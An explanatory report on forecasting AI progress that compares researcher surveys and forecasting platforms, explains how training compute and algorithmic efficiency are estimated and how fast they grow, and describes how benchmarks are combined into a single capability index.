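# Forecasting AI Progress with Quantitative Models

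## How people forecast AI progress, and where models come in

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when artificial intelligence will gain particular abilities, or how likely it is to gain them, such as doing a week of programming unaided or doing every job better than people. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how soon they need to prepare. Most forecasts come from human judgement. People weigh what they know, alone or in a group, and state a year or a percentage. A smaller body of work uses quantitative models, which calculate an answer from measured data and written assumptions. This section covers judgement first because it supplies many of the assumptions in those models.

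Long-range forecasters usually try to predict when some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters have never agreed on one definition, and the choice of definition shifts the predicted date by decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading venues. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors and 15% replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. To limit self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk, they paid respondents around $50 each and kept the invitation vague. Researchers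 who took their first degree in Asia were still underrepresented, replying at 84% of the average rate. They expected human-level machines sooner, so a representative sample would probably have produced somewhat earlier dates.

Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years until each. The other half see three spans of time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fill in the probabilities. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to each person's three points. This gives Fᵢ(t), the probability that person i would put on the milestone by year t. The group forecast is the plain average of those curves:

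F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It need not match any respondent's own answer.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter. A two-parameter curve cannot in general pass through three points, and some individual fits were bad. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98%. Over the whole sample, such errors nearly cancel out. The averaging rule matters more. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, so the average barely changes when one person's forecast is ten times lower. Adamczewski uses the median curve instead, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

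AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 1,580 usable responses, a 10% response rate, and a forecast of a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from.

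### Platforms and panels

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, forecast on a posted question and revise the forecast at any time. The site scores forecasters once a question resolves, and combines current forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They add that a platform has to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows the definition of AGI and probably leads to an earlier date than a broader one would.

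The Forecasting Research Institute selects its participants. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people chosen for accurate records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts, only some of them in AI. Over four stages, participants forecast alone and then in teams, and competed for prizes for persuasive written reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers could not score forecasts for 2060 in 2022, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answers. The published result for each group is the median of its members' forecasts.

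The superforecasters' median forecast for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

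The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), produced its first results in November 2025. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, the institute puts specific, quantifiable questions to experts, experienced forecasters and the general public, and tracks their accuracy over time. The panel's median forecasts conceal wide disagreement among experts. When asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics) by 2040, the most confident quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 81% and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues.

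Two less formal polls give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from the previous year's open survey for when AIs would be better than humans at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, and people who volunteer to forecast AI progress are unlikely to be representative of the field. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Of these researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was around 2029 to 2031. The sample is small, and 52.4% of respondents thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

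### Why the dates cannot be compared

| Who answered, and when | Event | 50% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | Portfolio.hu |
| The same survey | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 | Portfolio.hu |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own checkable criteria | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
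| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | One system passes four named tests | 2060 | Hadshar |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | The same four tests | 2046 | Hadshar |
| Open survey, 2025 round | AIs better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | about 2029–2031 | Playtech.ro |

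The table's rows differ in the event being forecast, the year the question was asked and the people who answered, so they don't show a spread of opinion about one event. For example, one event requires a system to pass four tests, which a chatbot might do without being able to wire a house. Another requires machines that can do every task, including physical work such as wiring a house, so it requires robots too.

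The 2023 AI Impacts survey assigned question versions at random, which isolates the effect of how the outcome is described. One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second group of 774 answered a similarly worded question about when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that meet the first description should meet the second or come close. Yet the first group's date was 2047 and the second group's was 2116.

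Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the task and occupation questions, but they point to two differences in the lead-up. Only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job likely to be among the last to go, which may have made respondents think of jobs that are hard to automate. The gap has persisted, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Adamczewski found that the earlier, task-based date gets far more coverage. When he pools both versions, he gets a median of 2073.

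The answer format also matters. Researchers who filled in years for given probabilities gave the task milestone even odds of arriving within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities for given years gave it even odds within 34 years. The 2047 forecast is therefore a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found an effect in the same direction in their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

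The XPT shows how much one group's forecasts can vary with the definition used. Superforecasters who gave even odds to "advanced AI" by 2060 gave only 13% to AGI by 2070 in a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They gave 3% to the same growth threshold being crossed by 2100. A later deadline cannot make an event less likely, so at least one of those answers did not reflect a settled view.

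Reviewers also get definitions wrong. The RAND text, which language models drafted and staff checked, at one point equates the AI Impacts milestone with machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey and describes a milestone that is much easier to meet.

Comparisons over time within one survey series are safer. The AI Impacts wording has barely changed, and the forecast date for its task question moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. The trend toward earlier dates since 2022 is fairly reliable, though the dates themselves are not.

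### What judgement leaves out

Question wording would matter less if forecasters explained their reasoning, because readers could then see which version of the question they had in mind. But surveys mostly collect numbers. The XPT did collect reasons, and Hadshar lists them: recent progress is impressive, performance may keep improving predictably as developers scale up, and new breakthroughs may be needed. A reader can't work out from these reasons how many years to subtract if scaling does continue. Over four months of argument, the spread of dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI specialists, of whom there were only nine.

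Participants in the same tournament also forecast some of the inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative system. With the superforecasters' answers as inputs, the model gave roughly a 35% chance by 2070. When asked about transformative AI directly, the same group gave 3.8%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, and Hadshar warns that the model's other parameters did not come from the superforecasters. Even so, a roughly tenfold difference suggests that people's beliefs about the inputs are inconsistent with their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, and nobody would have noticed this without the calculation.

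The other weakness is how researchers update their forecasts. The AI Impacts date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the following year, when ChatGPT was released. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the 50% date for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034. The date for human-level machines barely changed, from 2058 to 2060, although the 2019 survey used a looser definition (better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks). Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the combined date for human-level machines moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the sample was too small to distinguish this change from chance.

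Across the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast time to AGI fell from 45 years to 18, which does not support the old suspicion that forecasters always put it 15 to 25 years away. Crowd platforms react faster than surveys, but a platform's median still comes without an explanation of why it changed.

AI Impacts argues that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than the unspoken guesses of a few. It agrees that where trustworthy quantitative models exist, "of course those are better".

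### Two families of model

In this report, a quantitative model is a written procedure that turns stated inputs into a date or a probability. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how the output changes.

The 2023 survey contains a very simple forecasting model. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered since they entered it. If someone reports 40% in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question about all tasks and 93 from the one about all occupations. The inputs are still guesses, but critics can challenge specific assumptions, most obviously the constant pace, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

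That calculation belongs to the first family, trend extrapolation, in which forecasters choose a measured quantity, estimate how fast it grows, and extend the trend. A common example is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI system completes half the time, which the testing organisation METR introduced in 2025. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires 5.3 doublings. That takes about three years at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, or about a year and a half if the doubling time is half as long. The method needs few assumptions, but one is large: that the trend will continue as it did in the period the analyst chose to fit.

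Structural models, the second family, represent the causes of progress. Sarma and colleagues describe one that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Its parameters include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. AI that does part of the research speeds it up, which produces AI that can do more of it. A model like this can produce an acceleration that doesn't appear in past trends. But it depends on parameters that nobody has measured well, and in Davidson's model the ones about automation affect the result most.

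Building either kind takes two sorts of knowledge that one person seldom has. Machine-learning specialists know which numbers are meaningful. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, close to human experts' score of about 90%. A curve through those points flattens near the top because few questions remain that the models get wrong, so the flattening is not evidence of a slowdown in AI. Specialists also know when test questions have leaked into training data, and which inputs, such as computing power or better algorithms, plausibly drive results.

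Quantitative analysts help with estimation. When Adamczewski analyzed the survey, for example, the choice of curve mattered little, but the choice of average mattered a lot. Analysts also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. The confidence band around the 2023 survey forecast is narrower than the one for 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to growing agreement. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. Analysts can also test a model by running it on data that stop in 2022 and comparing its output with what followed, provided they keep later knowledge out of its design. Researchers can't redo their own forecasts this way because they already know what happened.

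## The inputs: compute, money and algorithmic efficiency

Many quantitative models start from an AI system's inputs: the computation used to train it, the money that pays for that computation, and the algorithms that determine how capable a system the computation produces. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power and investment are useful for forecasting because they follow from hardware economics and investors' large bets. But companies rarely publish the figures, so outsiders must estimate them.

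### Estimating training compute from outside

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of these figures and describes its methods in a guide, *Estimation*. If a developer reports a figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise its researchers count the operations or, if they know too little about the model to do that, estimate the total from the hardware.

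Counting requires two numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the tokens (fragments of text) it was trained on. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one contributes a multiplication and an addition, so a single pass over a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations in total:

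training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The original Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design underlies today's language models, had about 150 million parameters, excluding its word lookup tables. It trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 6 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch's slower, layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

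Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times the compute used to train the original Transformer.

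The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI reported that it trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second at the number format Epoch assumed, and Epoch put utilisation at 30%:

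2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30–50% utilisation. At 50%, the same run comes to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, so the assumed utilisation alone changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Epoch grades its training compute estimates by how much guessing they required, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is just over two years. A growth rate fitted to many models is much more reliable than any single estimate because errors in individual estimates partly cancel. Errors from an assumption that is wrong for all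 recent models would not cancel.

When a model has almost no published details, Epoch falls back on estimating its compute from its benchmark scores, using fitted curves that relate the two. Anyone studying how compute affects benchmark scores has to exclude these entries, or the argument becomes circular.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The growth rates below all come from Epoch AI, most of them from its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The interval for training compute comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, the longer trend from its data on models since 2010, and the single-site record from its data on data centres. OpenAI's figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

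| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Training compute of AI models generally | 4.4× | about 5.6 months | since 2010 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 6.6 months | recent years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
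| Largest single data centre | about 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's power capacity | about 3× | about 7 months | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | about 6 months | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |

The first few rows are consistent with each other. If spending on training grows 3.5× a year and the compute each dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, training compute should grow 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×. About three quarters of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. Forecasts of training compute therefore depend largely on how much companies will be willing and able to spend.

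Power is useful evidence because companies sometimes disclose it when they won't disclose anything about a model. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that this was equivalent to about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Estimates for the other leading developers are less certain. Google DeepMind's end-2025 figure has a 90% interval from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses.

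AI clusters have probably begun growing a little faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, whereas the single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The measures and periods differ, so the comparison is weak. Growth in sales of new chips has slowed, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×.

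### Why the inputs have become harder to read

The 5× trend describes the models that used the most compute. Until 2024 those were usually also the best models, but that is no longer a safe assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Had GPT-5 followed this pattern, it would have used around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

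Developers divide a training run into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it for particular kinds of work, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve models with extra post-training, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering.

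In Epoch's round-number example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same spending on post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have required more experiments and more training problems than OpenAI had time for, with competitors ahead of it in coding.

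In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Five-fold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. Someone who assumed that the best models followed the 5× trend would have greatly overestimated their compute, and would also have been surprised by how good they were.

Epoch expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a pace at which it would soon stop being a small part of the budget. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Such predictions have become hard to check because Epoch has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. An Epoch summary that covered the last quarter of 2025 still listed Grok 4, a mid-2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training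 run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer may have trained a much larger model without publishing it.

The final training run uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch cites in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. So GPT-5's total development may have used more compute than GPT-4.5's, even though its final run used less. Developers also use large models to write training material for smaller ones, and there is no agreed rule on whether to count the large model's compute in the small model's total.

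Developers can now also improve performance after training is over. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it generates more text before answering, which uses more compute each time someone runs it. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models, a larger share than in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6×. Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run models, so it explains less of the performance users see than it did in 2023.

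### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At 3× a year, a result that took 9 units of compute two years ago takes 1 unit today. Outsiders cannot measure this directly, and Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Most of the figures in circulation come from three of these estimates.

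The 3× figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, so they replaced N with N × e^(a(Y−Y₀)) and D with D × e^(b(Y−Y₀)), where Y is the year and Y₀ a base year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given error falls each year by a factor of e^(a+b), which is about 3 when fitted.

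This model assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, concedes this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill which finds that the assumption could make the model's estimate of growth too high or too low, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

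The 6× figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

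The estimate depends on k, which determines how much improvement is attributed to compute, with the rest credited to algorithms. The first two Llama families give estimates of 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 has a lower k and gives 20×. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the highest estimates. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of a benchmark index, it fits a line over time through the compute of the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×, so the choice of average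 changes the result almost fourfold, much as it did with the survey forecasts.

Extrapolating from a few data points can also give absurd estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, in a year. MIRI's forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

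The three figures disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, during a period that ended before reasoning models appeared. MIRI's figure covers catch-up, or how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing model. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the later developer can train on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it doesn't help the leading developer get further ahead.

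Some other evidence supports the lower end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. When it included only open models, to control for competition, and divided out cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about 3× a year. That figure measures efficiency in running models, not training them, so its agreement with the 2024 paper could be a coincidence.

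A more serious problem is that experiments with small models reproduce little of the estimated gain. The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They could account for less than 10×, and for less than 100× after adding innovations from the literature. Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a combined gain of over 20,000×. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of this gain, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest.

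If that is right, a few old inventions became more valuable as developers used more compute, and much of what looks like a steady stream of new algorithms is a side effect of that growth. However, this is a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM in the experiments used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, a million times less than the scale in question. The work also barely covers better training data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of the gains. He guesses that all software progress, including post-training, amounts to 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and admits that his guess might change from one day to the next.

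### What the disagreement does to a date

Forecasters combine the two trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor g, effective compute grows by c × g, and the time to a millionfold gain is

T = log(1,000,000) / log(c × g)

A millionfold gain equals three of the 100× steps that used to separate GPT generations. The table shows how many years that gain would take if compute keeps growing at its current rate of 5×, and if it grows at 2.5×, the rate at which chip sales are growing.

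| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute grows 5× | Compute grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 6× | 4.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 16× | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 60× | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 16× brings the date forward by almost two years. Raising the growth of training compute from 4× to 6×, Epoch's whole interval, moves it by about nine months when algorithmic progress is 3×. Measuring algorithmic progress more accurately would therefore help more than measuring compute more accurately, at least while compute stays on trend.

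The two lower rows are probably too optimistic for frontier models, since they use catch-up rates that include distillation. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic as well, because it is based on algorithms improving at the same pace when compute growth slows, and the scaling experiments give reason to doubt that. If slower compute growth also cut algorithmic progress from 3× to 2×, the wait would be 8.6 years instead of 6.9. The estimates could also be too pessimistic, because they leave out any speed-up from AI systems doing part of the research.

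### What could bend the trends

Chips are the most measurable constraint. Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

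On current evidence, power and construction affect the timing of compute growth more than they impose a hard ceiling on it. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already look at the largest sites of 2028, which are under construction or in planning. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing bigger opens first, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled every eleven months or so over that period, rather than every seven.

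Data is harder to judge. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's 15 trillion tokens are a twentieth of that. If a developer starting from there increased compute 5× a year and split the increase equally between model size and data, its token count would grow 2.2× a year and reach the limit in 3.7 years. Text written by other models could postpone this. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but it needs many realistic tasks with checkable answers, which also take time to build.

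Money looks like the tightest limit. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If that cost grew 3.5× a year, an equivalent run would cost $21 billion in 2028 and over $260 billion in 2030. By comparison, OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them dependent on borrowing, reserves or new investors for further growth.

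Epoch's publications differ in emphasis. Its dashboard describes the compute trends as likely to continue through 2030. Its May 2026 analysis concludes that, once the leading developers can no longer take share from other companies, 4× annual growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. It predicts that growth will slow but not stop, because constant spending would still add chips each year and the chips would keep improving. A model that extends 5× growth into the 2030s therefore assumes, explicitly or not, that AI will have begun to transform the economy that funds it.

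## Measuring capability on a scale that can be extended

Compute and money matter to a forecast because they help make AI systems more capable, so a forecaster also needs a measure of capability that covers many years. Most benchmarks, including MMLU, soon saturate, meaning that AI systems get few questions wrong. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how future AIs will score on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has built those benchmarks yet.

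A test can also be too hard to distinguish between weak models. OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

Researchers have found two ways to build a longer series of capability measurements. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and METR rates each task by how long it takes a person.

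### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the combined capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To calculate the score, Ho and colleagues use a relative of item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

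score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is higher when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty, and a higher α makes scores climb faster from near zero to near 100% as capability rises. Saturation is the flat top of this S-shaped curve. With α = 1, raising C − D from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98% to 99%.

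A small example shows how overlapping tests put different models on one scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and both it and a harder one have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Model B is newer, and its developer runs only the hard test, on which it scores 62%. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α for a score s.

1. A's 73% on the easy test gives C − D = 1, so A's capability is 1.
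2. A's 27% on the hard test gives C − D = −1, so that test's difficulty is 2.
3. B's 62% on the hard test gives C − D = 0.5, so B's capability is 2.5.

B is therefore 1.5 units ahead of A, and the formula predicts that B would score 92% on the easy test, which it never took. The comparison is possible because A took both tests.

The example assumed a slope for the hard test, which can't be estimated from a single shared model. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put the hard test's difficulty at 1.5 and B's capability at 1.75, halving B's lead. Estimating slopes requires many models with scores on many of the same tests, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model that had results on three benchmarks or fewer. That left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes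 that best fit those scores.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, the early reasoning model o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The published ECI rescales these numbers to make them easier to read.

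The formula fits fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of its errors come from specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that captures much of what a single score leaves out. Its author named this dimension "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

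Estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of their results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit probably overstates how hard those benchmarks are. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. The collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

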